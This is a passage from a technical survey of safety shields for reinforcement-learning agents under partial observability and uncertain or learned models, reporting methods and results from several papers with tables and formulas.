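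Krishna and colleagues argue that the usual mathematics makes the problem look worse than it is. It treats the environment as an opponent, so a door may open whenever the vacuum robot is far away and shut as it approaches. It also doesn't require the robot to clean any room if a single door stays shut, so the robot can "win" by parking in front of a door to keep it shut. Their method computes a library of strategies in advance, one for each set of doors that might keep opening, and none of them blocks a door. At run time, monitors estimate which doors do keep opening, and the robot picks strategies from the library with probabilities that match those estimates. In the long run, it settles on the strategy that cleans as many rooms as those doors allow. This took a few hundred steps in the benchmark tests, although the theoretical limit is exponential.

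The method no longer needs every door to keep opening, but it adds two conditions on the environment that the original contract did not have. The same doors must keep opening whatever the robot does, as long as it doesn't block them, and the time between their openings must have some upper limit, which the robot doesn't need to know. The robot can't verify either condition during a run. The library of strategies also doubles in size with each door, so ten doors require 1,024 strategies.

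A deadline would make the assumption testable. If the mine's designers assume that methane clears at least once every 50 steps, the monitor can detect a violation at step 50 and start a repair. But if they set the deadline too low, the repair may remove a goal that the system could have met by waiting longer.

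## What happens when the agent cannot see exactly where it is?

Most of the shields described so far take the agent's exact state as their input. A real agent has to infer its state from cameras and other sensors, whose readings can be ambiguous or wrong. Suppose an aircraft is taxiing near one edge of a taxiway, and the camera image could show either edge. At the left edge it has to steer right to stay on the tarmac, and at the right edge it has to steer left. Each position has a safe action, but no action is safe in both, so a shield that tolerates no risk blocks them all and the aircraft is in a deadlock.

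### Sets of possible states

Researchers model such agents with a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). It adds observations to an MDP, with a function $O(z\mid s)$ that gives the probability of observing $z$ in state $s$. The agent's *belief* assigns a probability to every state, given all it has done and observed so far. The *belief support* is the set of states with a probability above zero, in other words the states the agent may be in. If the support is $B$ and the agent takes action $a$ and then observes $z$, the new support is

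$$B'=\{s' : O(z\mid s')>0 \text{ and } P(s,a,s')>0 \text{ for some } s\in B\}.$$

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2023), Carr, Jansen and colleagues build a shield from these sets. They rely on a theorem that the support alone determines whether the agent can still meet a requirement that allows no risk. The agent's policy has to be safe from every state in the set, so a state with a probability of one in a million counts as much as any other. The model therefore has to contain the right transitions and observations, but their exact probabilities don't matter.

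The computation works like a static shield's, but with sets of states in place of single states. A set is winning if some policy meets the requirement from it, and the shield allows an action only if every set it can lead to is winning.

An allowed action therefore has to be safe in every state in the set, but this condition is not enough. A little earlier on the taxiway, going straight may be safe wherever the aircraft is, but lead to the ambiguous image, where no single action is safe in every possible state. A shield that checked only the current set of states would allow the move and then deadlock. Working backwards over sets of states rules out the move in advance, but requires much more computation.

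### Deep reinforcement learning with a partial view

Carr and colleagues warn that a shield designed only to avoid unsafe states may block every action. They therefore use reach-avoid requirements, under which the agent must also remain able to reach the goal. A set of possible states from which it cannot do so is never winning, so the shield keeps the agent out of it.

During training, a program updates the set after each observation, looks up the allowed actions, and lets the learning algorithm choose only from those. The researchers tested this with five deep-learning algorithms on six grid tasks, such as reaching a goal past moving robots or refuelling before the tank runs dry. Computing each shield took a few minutes at most.

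The main results are for REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes actions more likely if high rewards followed them. Without a shield, the agent broke the safety rules in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes across the six tasks, and there were still 1,023 violations after training. With a shield, there were none. The researchers also tested whether better information would be enough by giving unshielded agents the current set as an extra input. This helped the agents learn, but they still took unsafe actions because the set describes where the agent may be now, not where an action leads.

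The shield also sped up learning, mainly because it prevented episodes from ending early. In a task with obstacles, an agent that acted at random crashed after about 12 steps. A random agent with a shield reached the goal after about 47 steps, so it collected a reward it could learn from. In another task, the unshielded agent learned to stay in a corner beyond the other robot's reach and scored −100, while the best possible score was 991.

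The benefit was small in the Evade task, where a random agent reached the goal in about 1% of episodes without a shield and in 8% with one. The shield seldom blocked a move there. When it did, the agent could usually take another move that was just as good, or scan its surroundings to narrow down where it was. The blocked moves also led to collisions so rarely that the unshielded agent earned almost the same reward.

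### Checking one action or the whole plan

An agent can also plan at run time instead of learning a policy beforehand. *Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning* (POMCP) represents the belief by a large sample of possible states, called particles. Before each step, the planner picks a particle, simulates a sequence of actions from it, and repeats this thousands of times. It then takes the action with the highest average total reward in the simulations. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) combines this planner with a partly static shield. A program computes the winning sets in advance, and the planner checks its actions against them at run time.

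In one example, a robot with noisy sensors crosses a slippery 6-by-6 grid to a flag in the opposite corner. Each move has an 80% chance of taking it one cell and a 20% chance of taking it two. The robot gains 1,000 points for reaching the flag, and loses 1 point for each step and 5 points for hitting an obstacle. One obstacle is in the fifth cell of the top row.

The robot starts in the first cell and moves east, so it is now in the second or third. Based on the slipperiness alone, it has a 20% chance of being in the third, so a second move east would hit the obstacle with probability $0.2\times 0.2=4\%$. This risk lowers the expected score by only 0.2 points, so an unshielded planner may well choose the move. The shield blocks it because the robot could end up in the third, fourth or fifth cell, and a set of cells that contains an obstacle cannot be winning.

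Checking only the next action before the search begins is enough to block this move. But the simulations can still run through obstacles later, so the planner may prefer an action because of a route that the shield will block when the robot gets there. The shield can instead check every action in every simulation and reject any that leads to a set that is not winning. Both methods are equally safe, but the second gives the planner more realistic estimates.

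### One large shield or several small ones

Sheng and colleagues also compare a single shield for the whole grid with separate shields for its four rooms. The program starts with the room that contains the flag and computes its winning sets. The cells through which the robot can safely enter that room then become goals for the neighbouring rooms, and the program works outwards until nothing changes.

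Every set this method accepts is winning in the whole grid, but the method can miss some winning sets. In a second example, the robot is in the fourth cell of the top row, just inside the second room. Moving east might take it into an obstacle in the sixth cell, and moving south would probably take it into another obstacle directly below. But it can go back west into the first room and try again until a slip moves it two cells, from the third to the fifth. It can go on from there.

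A single shield for the whole grid allows this, but the separate shields don't. The fourth cell is winning only if the cells to its west are, and those are winning only if the fourth cell is. The program has to establish that one side is winning before it can establish the other, so it accepts neither.

The table shows the average score over ten runs in seven of the nine test settings. "Next" means the planner checked only the next action, and "all" means it checked every simulated action. A dash means the program could not compute the winning sets within an hour.

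| Task | States | Unsafe visits, no shield | Score, no shield | One shield, next | One shield, all | Small shields, next | Small shields, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | 82 | 1.9 | 974 | 944 | 962 | 939 | 964 |
| Refuelling | 272 | 20.4 | 861 | 796 | 940 | 913 | 918 |
| Refuelling | 470 | 40.0 | 742 | −262 | 905 | −260 | 761 |
| Refuelling | 1,081 | 192.1 | −199 | – | – | −248 | 934 |
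| Rock collection | 4,157 | 0.7 | 1,001 | 493 | 1,021 | 841 | 1,062 |
| Rock collection | 37,000 | 0.5 | 1,013 | – | – | 407 | 1,092 |
| Rock collection | 1,200,000 | 1.9 | 1,008 | – | – | −119 | 540 |

None of the shielded robots entered an unsafe state. Checking every simulated action nearly always gave a better score, and in the refuelling task the robot succeeded only with these checks. Reaching the target in that task earns 1,000 points, so an average of −262 without full checking suggests that the robot kept losing points for steps and fuel without arriving. The shield kept the target reachable, but the planner didn't get there because it relied on forbidden routes.

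The small shields handled a model with 1.2 million states, while the single shield failed at 1,081 states in the refuelling task. But in the largest model, even the better method scored only about half as much as the unshielded planner.

Sheng and colleagues call the effect of shielding on search time negligible. Shielded searches averaged at most 1.41 seconds per step, but the change relative to the unshielded planner varied widely. On the 82-state obstacle grid, checking every action with the single shield more than doubled search time, from 0.13 to 0.32 seconds. In the 1,081-state refuelling task, search time fell from 1.54 to 0.62 seconds because the shield cut off many branches of the search.

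Using particles weakens the guarantee because a sample can leave out an unlikely state, whereas Carr and colleagues' shield tracks every possible state. If the robot is in some state with probability 1 in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 particles misses that state about 90% of the time, and the planner may then allow an action that is unsafe there. More particles reduce this risk but take more time.

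### Walking among pedestrians

This shield assumes that the obstacles stay where they are. Sheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, extend it to a robot that moves among pedestrians. The robot can see the pedestrians, but knows its own position only to within a block of 2 by 2 cells. The program computes new winning sets at every step:

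1. A neural network predicts where each pedestrian will be one, two and three steps ahead.
2. The program compares its earlier predictions with what happened and draws a circle around each new prediction, large enough to contain the true position with a probability of about 95%. In an example with one pedestrian, the radius is 0.74 cells for one step ahead and 1.33 for two. After a miss the program aims for slightly higher coverage, which can widen the circles, and after each hit for slightly lower coverage.
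3. It marks as unsafe every cell that is closer to a circle than the required distance of half a cell.
4. It works backwards from the third step to find the winning sets.

If $F_k$ is the set of unsafe cells $k$ steps ahead, the winning sets for the third step are those that contain no cell of $F_3$. For the earlier steps,

$$W_k=\{B : B\cap F_k=\emptyset \text{ and some action leads only to sets in } W_{k+1}\}.$$

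The planner checks the first three actions of each simulation against these sets and leaves later ones unchecked.

The experiments used recorded pedestrian movements from three places, with between 35 and 200 people. The table shows results for the most crowded setting in each place, averaged over 100 runs. The safety rate is the share of time the robot kept the required distance.

| Scene | Pedestrians | Safety rate, no shield | Safety rate, shield without circles | Safety rate, shield with circles | Seconds to target, no shield | Seconds to target, shield with circles |
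|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 65 | 87.2% | 94.3% | 96.7% | 21.2 | 22.6 |
| Hotel | 55 | 92.1% | 95.7% | 98.2% | 20.2 | 20.3 |
| GC | 200 | 89.5% | 93.1% | 95.1% | 39.6 | 74.3 |

The shield with circles met the 95% target in all nine settings. Planning a step took 0.35 seconds instead of 0.28. The shield made trips only slightly longer, except in the densest scene, where the trip took almost twice as long.

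At a safety rate of 95%, the robot can still be too close to someone for one second in twenty. In the densest scene, its closest approach averaged 0.25 cells, half the required distance, so a typical run included at least one violation. The method also assumes that the robot's current set is winning. If a pedestrian turns unexpectedly, the new predictions can put part of that set inside an unsafe area, and the robot may have no allowed action left.

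### When the sensor can mistake almost anything for anything

A shield based on supports works best if each observation rules out most states. A neural network that reads camera images may, in rare cases, confuse almost any position with almost any other. The support then includes nearly every state, and the shield treats a state with a probability of 0.01% the same as one with a probability of 49%.

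*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* keeps the probabilities, but accounts for the uncertainty in estimating them from a limited number of labelled images. If a network recognised a position correctly in 90 of 100 images, its true success rate for that position is between about 82% and 95%, with 95% confidence. The designers calculate such an interval for every combination of position and network output. They also compute an ordinary shield, which lists the safe actions in each state for an agent with perfect perception.

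At run time, the shield maintains an *envelope*, a range for the probability of each state that covers every belief consistent with the intervals. It allows action $a$ if

$$\min_{b\,\in\,\text{envelope}}\ \sum_{s\,:\,a\text{ is safe in }s} b(s)\ \ge\ \beta,$$

where $\beta$ is the required probability that the action is safe.

Suppose the aircraft is at the left edge with a probability between 40% and 60%, and otherwise at the right edge. The network now reports "left", which it does 70–90% of the time at the left edge and 20–40% of the time at the right. The least favourable combination gives a probability of

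$$\frac{0.4\times 0.7}{0.4\times 0.7+0.6\times 0.4}=53.8\%$$

that the aircraft is at the left edge, and the most favourable gives 87.1%. Steering right is safe only at the left edge, so the shield allows it if $\beta$ is 50% and blocks it if $\beta$ is 60%. A shield that used the middle of each range would calculate 72.7% and allow the turn in both cases.

### Fewer failures, more deadlocks

The paper compares this envelope shield with four simpler ones:

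- The *support shield* is that of Carr and colleagues.
- The *observation shield* uses only the latest observation.
- The *single-belief shield* keeps one belief, calculated from the best estimate of each probability.
- The *sampling shield* tracks 500 beliefs drawn from within the intervals.

All of them corrected the same controller, which had been trained without a shield, by replacing each blocked action with a random allowed one. The aircraft-taxiing task has 16 states and 16 possible observations. In the obstacle task, the agent has to tell 50 states apart with only three observations. The refuelling task has 344 states and 29 observations, and the agent cannot directly observe whether it is about to crash or run out of fuel. The fourth task is balancing a pole on a cart.

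The table shows the share of 200 runs that ended in failure or deadlock. For each shield, it uses the value of $\beta$ with the fewest failures. Each run used observation probabilities drawn at random from the intervals.

| Shield | Taxiing: failed | Taxiing: deadlocked | Obstacles: failed | Obstacles: deadlocked | Refuelling: failed | Refuelling: deadlocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 9% | 91% | 1% | 99% | too large | too large |
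| Observation | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1% | 99% | 0% | 97.5% |
| Envelope | 25.5% | 21.5% | 5.5% | 80.5% | too large | too large |
| Sampling | 26.5% | 26.5% | 8.5% | 86% | 0% | 100% |
| Single-belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52.5% | 0% | 84% |

The support and observation shields had the fewest failures in the taxiing task, but only because nearly every run ended in a deadlock. The network's errors left no winning set, so the support shield blocked almost every action from the start. The envelope shield completed 53% of its runs. It failed less often than the single-belief shield but deadlocked somewhat more often.

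Part of that advantage may be luck. The envelope shield's failure rate of 25.5% is the lowest of nine settings. At the strictest setting, where one would expect fewer failures, the shield failed in 34% of runs. Lowering the single-belief shield's $\beta$ from 95% to 90% also cut its deadlocks from 15.5% to 1% of runs, while its failures rose only from 35.5% to 36%. It then completed 63% of runs, more than the envelope shield did at any setting.

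When an optimisation program chose the observation probabilities to cause as many failures as possible, the envelope shield failed in 27% of taxiing runs and the single-belief shield in 37.5%. The difference in failure rates was about the same as before, but the envelope shield now deadlocked in 34.5% of runs and the single-belief shield in 14%.

In the pole-balancing task, each observation almost identifies the state, and every shield tested completed at least 97% of its runs without a deadlock. In the refuelling task, with $\beta$ lowered to 50%, the simple observation shield completed 97% of its runs and failed in the other 3%. Whether a more elaborate shield is worthwhile therefore depends on the sensor and on whether a deadlock is better than a failure, as it usually is for an aircraft that can stop and call a pilot.

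The envelope shield provides only a weak guarantee. In these tasks, the probability of staying safe for $H$ steps is at least $\beta^H$, provided the true observation probabilities lie within the intervals. With $\beta=0.9$, this lower bound is only 12% for the 20-step taxiing task, although 74.5% of the runs avoided failure.

### Why a guarantee may have to assume that deadlocks never happen

Scarbro and colleagues based their 2025 taxiing shield on *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that makes a classifier return a set of answers instead of one. They used labelled images to adjust the size of the sets so that a set contains the true position with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield allows an action only if it is safe for every position in the set. It uses only the current image and weights every position in the set equally.

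A higher confidence level requires larger sets, and a larger set is less likely to have an action that is safe throughout. In this study, the shield for perfect perception left at least one action in every position, so the deadlocks were entirely due to uncertainty about the aircraft's position. *Interval POMDP Shielding* tested the method on images from the same simulation. At 99.5% confidence, the aircraft failed in 12.5% of runs and deadlocked in 85.5%. At 95%, it never deadlocked but failed in 75% of runs. The single-belief shield completed 38% of its runs on these images, more than the conformal shield did at either level.

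Deadlocks also limit what Scarbro and colleagues can prove. Their theorem covers an agent with perfect perception and a shield that allows an action only if its risk is at most $\lambda$. The probability of reaching an unsafe state within $n$ steps is then at most

$$1-(1-\lambda)^n,$$

provided that the agent starts in a state with an allowed action and never reaches a deadlock. With $\lambda=1\%$, the bound for 20 steps is 18%. The proof goes forward one step at a time. Each allowed action preserves at least a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the remaining probability of safety. In a deadlock there is no allowed action, so the argument cannot continue.

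Scarbro and colleagues show that there is no general limit on how often deadlocks occur, so such a limit cannot replace the assumption. Suppose the shield accepts a risk of up to 10%, and every action in some state carries a risk of 10.1%, which makes that state a deadlock. An action that leads there with probability 99%, and otherwise to permanent safety, has a risk of $0.99\times 10.1\%=9.999\%$, so the shield allows it. If the risk in the deadlock state is closer to 10%, the shield allows actions that lead there with a probability even closer to 100%, and this probability can be made as close to 100% as one likes. For a particular system, designers may be able to remove such deadlocks by changing the risk limit or the horizon.

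The theorem doesn't extend to the conformal shield, for which Scarbro and colleagues prove no overall safety bound. Even the 95% probability that each set contains the true position is guaranteed only if the aircraft meets the same mix of situations as in the calibration images. The researchers collected those images at randomly chosen positions, but a shielded aircraft visits some positions more often than others. They suggest gathering new images with the shield switched on, recalibrating, and repeating, but leave to future work whether this would secure the guarantee.

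## What happens when the shield's model is wrong, incomplete or out of date?

Every safety proof for a shield, static or online, is about a model. If the real environment behaves differently from the model, the proof no longer applies, even when the agent knows exactly where it is. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that all safety guarantees of shielding rely on the model, and that assuming a complete one is generally unrealistic. An accurate model is the "central assumption" of shielding, according to the abstract of a talk at the programming conference ECOOP (2026).

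Computing the verdicts at run time doesn't remove this assumption. An online shield starts each calculation from the agent's current state, but it predicts the next states with a stored model. Suppose the model for the vehicle approaching the wall includes no wind, and a steady tailwind now carries the moving vehicle one cell further in every step. The vehicle then needs 14 cells to stop from speed 5, while the shield still calculates 10.

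| Situation | Cells needed, shield's model | Cells needed, real | What the shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d=16$, $v=5$ | 10 | 14 | holding speed or braking |
| $d=10$, $v=5$ | 10 | 14 | braking |
| $d=5$, $v=4$ | 6 | 9 | nothing |

At $d=16$ the agent holds its speed. The shield's model predicts that the vehicle will reach $d=11$, but the wind takes it to $d=10$, which is a dangerous state. The shield now has the correct position, but it calculates that 10 cells are just enough to stop and lets the vehicle brake. One step later no action passes the check, and the vehicle crashes two steps after that. Braking at $d=16$ would have prevented the crash. A static shield computed from the same model would have failed in the same way.

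### Guarding against a whole range of models

A shield that allowed for the wind without knowing whether it would blow would have made the vehicle brake in time. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to uncertain probabilities. They use a *robust MDP*, which gives each action in each state a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of possible probability distributions over the next states. An imaginary opponent picks the worst distribution from the set. The lowest risk that the agent can guarantee from a state that is not yet unsafe is then

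$$\beta(s)=\min_a\ \max_{\mu\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,\beta(s'),$$

with $\beta(s)=1$ for unsafe states.

The shield also keeps a risk budget $y$, which starts at the limit for the whole run. Along with each action, the agent chooses a budget $v(s')$ for every possible next state, which must be at least $\beta(s')$. If the agent doesn't choose at random, the shield requires that

$$\max_{\mu\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,v(s')\le y.$$

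Heck and colleagues' crossroads, with a reckless route in each street and a limit of 50%, illustrates the rule. If the wind is equally likely to blow the drone left or right, the agent can assign a budget of 100% to the left street and 0% to the right. But if the designers know only that the wind blows left with 40% to 60% probability, the agent can assign at most 83% to the left, because $0.6\times 83\%\approx 50\%$. It may then take the reckless route there with up to 83% probability.

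Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that follows the shield stays within the limit for every model in the set. If $\beta$ is exact, the agent can also earn as much reward as the best policy that is safe for the whole set. This doesn't contradict Heck and colleagues' proof that no shield can be both safe and maximally permissive. Here the agent has to divide its budget among the possible outcomes before it knows which one will occur, so the shield doesn't depend on a guess about what the agent would have done in the others.

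The sets come from data. A program samples every action in every state many times and calculates an interval for each probability. If an outcome never occurred in $N$ samples, its probability may still be as high as

$$1-(\tau/2)^{1/N},$$

where $\tau$ is the accepted chance that this one interval is wrong. For a model with 1,000 transitions and an overall confidence of 95%, this upper limit is 65% after 10 samples, 10% after 100 and 1% after 1,000. If the designers don't know which transitions are possible, they must also assume a minimum probability for each, because no number of samples can rule out an arbitrarily rare one.

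The researchers tested the shield on two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and *Pac-Man*, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair. A shield built from the most likely probabilities alone often broke the safety limit when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields kept to the limit, but earned less reward until they had more data. But in a slippery version of *Pac-Man*, the smallest samples left so much uncertainty that no robust shield met the limit. The measured safety rates rest on only 15 test episodes for each of three training runs, so the proof is stronger evidence than the measurements.

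The guarantee begins only after the sampling, which has to cover every action in every state, including the dangerous ones, so the method needs a simulator or existing records. The guarantee also doesn't cover later changes in the environment. For example, ten thousand samples taken in still air would give a narrow interval around a value that is wrong once the wind rises.

### Working from a fixed record

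In *offline reinforcement learning*, the agent learns only from a record of past behaviour. The standard methods start from the policy that produced the record and change it where there is enough data, so that performance is unlikely to fall. But the old policy may itself be unsafe. Galesloot and colleagues calculate intervals from the same record, block every action whose worst-case risk is too high, and apply this shield to both the changes and the old policy. If the designers know which transitions are possible, as the method assumes, then with high probability each allowed action leaves the agent able to meet the risk limit from that point on. The shield does not account for risks already taken.

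The benefit was greatest when data was scarce. In a *Pac-Man* task with 118,000 states, the average score of the worst 1% of shielded runs was higher than the average across all unshielded runs, for every dataset size. On a slippery grid with holes, small datasets produced policies that stalled, avoiding the holes but never reaching the goal. More data sometimes made the shielded old policy worse, because the intervals narrowed, more actions met the unchanged risk limit, and the shield again allowed some of the old policy's poorer choices.

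### Learning a model from nothing

If there is no record, the shield can learn its model while the agent explores. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, assume no prior knowledge of the system. Their program stores the agent's experience as a tree of actions and outcomes, then merges states that have behaved alike so far. If driving east has ended in a crash in one state, the shield also blocks it in every state merged with that one. Merging produces an automaton, which the program turns into a safety game and solves in the usual way. The program repeats this process regularly as the agent gains experience.

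Two changes keep the shield from blocking too much at the beginning. The program merges two states only if they share a long enough sequence of actions and outcomes. It also treats untried actions as safe, since blocking them would stop exploration. The agent may therefore have to have an accident before the shield can prevent similar ones. Waga and colleagues' safety proof applies only once the learned automaton covers everything the real system can do. It also assumes that the system is deterministic given the moves of the agent and the environment.

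In all seven test tasks, the shielded agent had the fewest training episodes with undesired behaviour. The reduction was about 77% in a car-racing task, but only 20% in a grid world with another robot, from 6,996 to 5,623. After training, shielding raised the share of safe test episodes from 57% to 100% for a simulated taxi, but lowered it from 80% to 73% for the grid-world robot, whose average reward also fell from 0.37 to 0.07. Waga and colleagues think mistaken generalisation probably blocked some useful exploration in the grid world. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) extends the approach to random environments by alternating between collecting experience, learning an MDP and computing a shield.

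### Known transitions, unknown probabilities

Designers often know what can happen without knowing how often. They may know that a robot can slip to either side on a wet floor, for example, but not the probability. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from this kind of knowledge. Their algorithm estimates the probabilities, updates the shield and trains the agent in a single loop:

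1. Before the first episode and then after every $u$ episodes, the program estimates the probabilities from its counts of past transitions and computes a new shield.
2. In each step, the agent takes a random action with probability 5%, even if the shield would block it. Otherwise it takes the allowed action that it currently rates highest.
3. The program counts the transition, and the agent updates its policy.

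The shield stays fixed within an episode, which avoids the unsafe effects of changing it partway through. If $\text{safe}_h(s,a)$ is the estimated probability of staying safe for $h$ steps after action $a$, provided that the agent then acts as safely as possible, the shield is

$$\text{shield}(s)=\begin{cases}\{a:\text{safe}_h(s,a)\ge 1-\theta\} & \text{if this set is not empty}\\ \{a:\text{safe}_h(s,a)\ge \max_{a'}\text{safe}_h(s,a')-\kappa\} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

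The second line prevents deadlock by allowing the safest action and any other action within $\kappa$ of it. In the standard setting, $\theta$ is 5%, $\kappa$ is 1%, $h$ is 100 steps and $u$ is 1,000 episodes.

The method gives no guarantee during training. Like the thresholds of Jansen and colleagues, it doesn't account for risks already taken, and the random actions bypass it. A 100-step episode has a 99.4% chance of containing at least one random action.

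Brorholt and colleagues tested the method in five environments:

- In *aircraft*, a plane has to keep its vertical distance from another plane that changes altitude at random.
- In *antlion*, an ant has to get round a predator to a goal, and is more likely to slip towards the predator the closer it gets.
- In *sinkholes*, the agent chooses among several goals with different rewards and must avoid holes on the way.
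- In *crossroads*, which is unrelated to Heck and colleagues' example, the agent picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. One is safe, and the other pays more but carries a risk at every step.
- In *gravity*, a spacecraft-like agent collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well. Later checkpoints are riskier, and the agent can leave early.

In most environments, the learned shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield that knew the true probabilities, but uncertainty reduced the reward. In the gravity task, the trained policy was unsafe in about 4% of episodes with either shield, but earned 8.3 points with the learned shield and 19.9 with the informed one. An unshielded agent earned 30.4 points and was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes, despite heavy penalties.

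### More updates are not always better

Updating a shield more often might improve it. The table shows the average reward of the finished policies over 100 training runs, with the share of unsafe episodes in brackets. Each column is for a different number of episodes between updates.

| Task | 250 episodes | 500 episodes | 1,000 episodes | 1,500 episodes | 2,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
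| Aircraft | 14.94 (12.9%) | 14.99 (10.5%) | 14.89 (8.3%) | 14.81 (7.8%) | 14.72 (7.0%) |
| Antlion | −10.74 (9.7%) | −10.46 (11.0%) | 5.27 (4.5%) | 6.17 (3.7%) | 6.06 (4.0%) |
| Sinkholes | 78.71 (5.4%) | 84.78 (4.1%) | 57.05 (3.6%) | 54.40 (3.6%) | 57.93 (3.6%) |
| Crossroads | 5.12 (0%) | 5.12 (0%) | 5.12 (0%) | 5.12 (0%) | 5.12 (0%) |
| Gravity | −2.32 (0%) | 2.95 (1.9%) | 8.27 (3.9%) | 11.02 (3.5%) | 12.92 (8.2%) |

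Frequent updates made the finished policy less safe in the aircraft and antlion tasks. In the gravity task they made it safer, but the agent earned almost no reward. Brorholt and colleagues conclude that no single update interval is best. They don't explain the pattern, but the timing of the first update may be part of the reason. Before that update, every action looks unsafe, so the shield mostly uses its second rule, which allows nearly all actions when they look about equally bad. A late first update therefore gives the agent more time to gather varied experience before the shield starts to restrict it. Updates also disrupted learning in three tasks, where reward fell after an update and recovered only once the agent had adapted to the new set of allowed actions.

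The shield's horizon had an even larger effect in two of the tasks.

| Horizon in steps | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 75 | 13.55 | 6.9% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% | 5.12 | 0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% | 5.12 | 0% |

At the crossroads, the agent took the risky road unless the horizon covered the road's full length. In the gravity task, the agent became safer but earned less reward each time the horizon was extended, because cautious estimates of many small risks add up to a large estimated risk. In the aircraft task, extending the horizon beyond 25 steps changed nothing, because episodes end after 20.

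### How caution can confine the agent to an early route

Surprisingly, the cautious shields didn't always produce the safest policies. Suppose an agent can take route A, which has a true risk of 8%, or route B, which has a true risk of 2%. It found A first and has used it 500 times, so its estimate of A's risk ranges from 6% to 11%. It has tried B only ten times, so its estimate for B ranges from 0% to 30%. A cautious (*robust*) shield judges each route by the upper end of its range. Both upper ends exceed a 5% limit, so the shield allows only A, whose upper end is lower. Nearly all new data then comes from A, which narrows A's range further, while B continues to look dangerous because the agent hardly ever tries it.

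Brorholt and colleagues report this trap in the aircraft task. The agent found an imperfect route early, and the shield rated it as safer than less explored states. Later versions of the shield kept the agent on that route, although a safer one might have existed. The agent may well reach its goal, so it isn't in a deadlock, but it is confined to a mediocre route because the shield can't distinguish a known danger from a lack of data.

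Using a single best estimate for each probability doesn't solve the problem. In the antlion task, agents whose shield used such estimates almost never left the area around the start. The estimates start with all possible outcomes equally likely and need a lot of data to change substantially. For an action with two possible outcomes, one of them a slip, the estimated chance of slipping is still 32% after ten attempts without a slip, and 7.6% after a hundred.

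The algorithm's random actions are one remedy, because they let the agent try actions the shield would block. When the researchers restricted random actions to allowed ones, the agent generally stopped exploring new actions once the shield had found an acceptable route. In the antlion and gravity tasks, it then missed routes with higher rewards. Another remedy is an *optimistic* shield, which uses the lower end of each risk interval. In the example, it would rate B at 0% and allow it, and further attempts would show that B is safer. But it would also rate an untested route with a true risk of 25% at 0%, and would block it only after enough bad experience.

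One of the two optimistic versions led to a safer policy than the standard cautious shield in the aircraft task (unsafe in 5.2% of episodes, compared with 8.3%), but a less safe one in the antlion task (6.0%, compared with 4.5%). Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with an optimistic shield and tightening the risk limit over time, but have not tested this. Tightening the shield later would be too late for a robot that must avoid even a few accidents at the start.

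### Inferring hidden conditions at run time

Counting transitions works if the probabilities stay the same for thousands of episodes. It is too slow if a robot's load or the friction of the floor changes from one episode to the next. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, prepare for such changes in advance. They train a set of neural networks $g_1,\dots,g_k$ on simulated runs under many different conditions, and predict the next state as a weighted sum:

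$$\hat{s}_{t+1}=\sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\,g_i(s_t,a_t).$$

At run time the networks stay fixed, and the program fits only the weights $b_i$ to the most recent transitions, which takes little computation. The weights describe the current conditions, and the agent's policy receives them as an extra input. A simple version for the vehicle would predict the distance it moves as $b_1$ times its speed plus $b_2$. In still air, $b_1=1$ and $b_2=0$. After two moves at different speeds in a steady tailwind, the fitted value of $b_2$ would be 1, and the shield would require 14 cells to stop from speed 5.

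When the robot gets close to a hazard, the shield samples several actions from the agent's policy and predicts where each would lead. It subtracts a safety margin based on how wrong recent predictions have been, using a conformal method like the one in Sheng and colleagues' shield for pedestrians. The shield then picks at random among the best actions that still look safe, or takes the least unsafe one if none do. It usually looks only one or two steps ahead, so it can prevent an imminent collision but doesn't check whether the robot can still get back to safety. Two steps would be too few for the vehicle at speed 5.

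The guarantee concerns the share of unsafe steps in the long run. If each prediction stays within its margin with probability at least $1-\delta$, that share is at most

$$\delta+\bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta),$$

where $\bar\epsilon$, a number between 0 and 1, accounts for situations in which no safe action is available. In the experiments $\delta$ was 2%, so even with $\bar\epsilon=0$ the bound permits 20 unsafe steps in 1,000.

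Kwon and colleagues tested two simulated robots on four tasks, including reaching a target and pushing an object. During training, they scaled gravity, mass, friction, damping and inertia by factors of 0.3 to 1.7. They then tested the agents with values outside this range and with more obstacles. They combined the shield with a training method that steers the policy away from risky actions. The combination balanced reward and safety better than six existing methods, even though those methods received the true hidden values. Either part alone did less well than the combination. Episodes took 5% to 45% longer to run than with the learning algorithm alone.

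The researchers name false confidence as the main risk. The networks can represent only conditions similar to those in their training data, so the shield may fail without warning in more extreme conditions. The researchers recommend using the shield as one of several safety layers and monitoring how often it intervenes.

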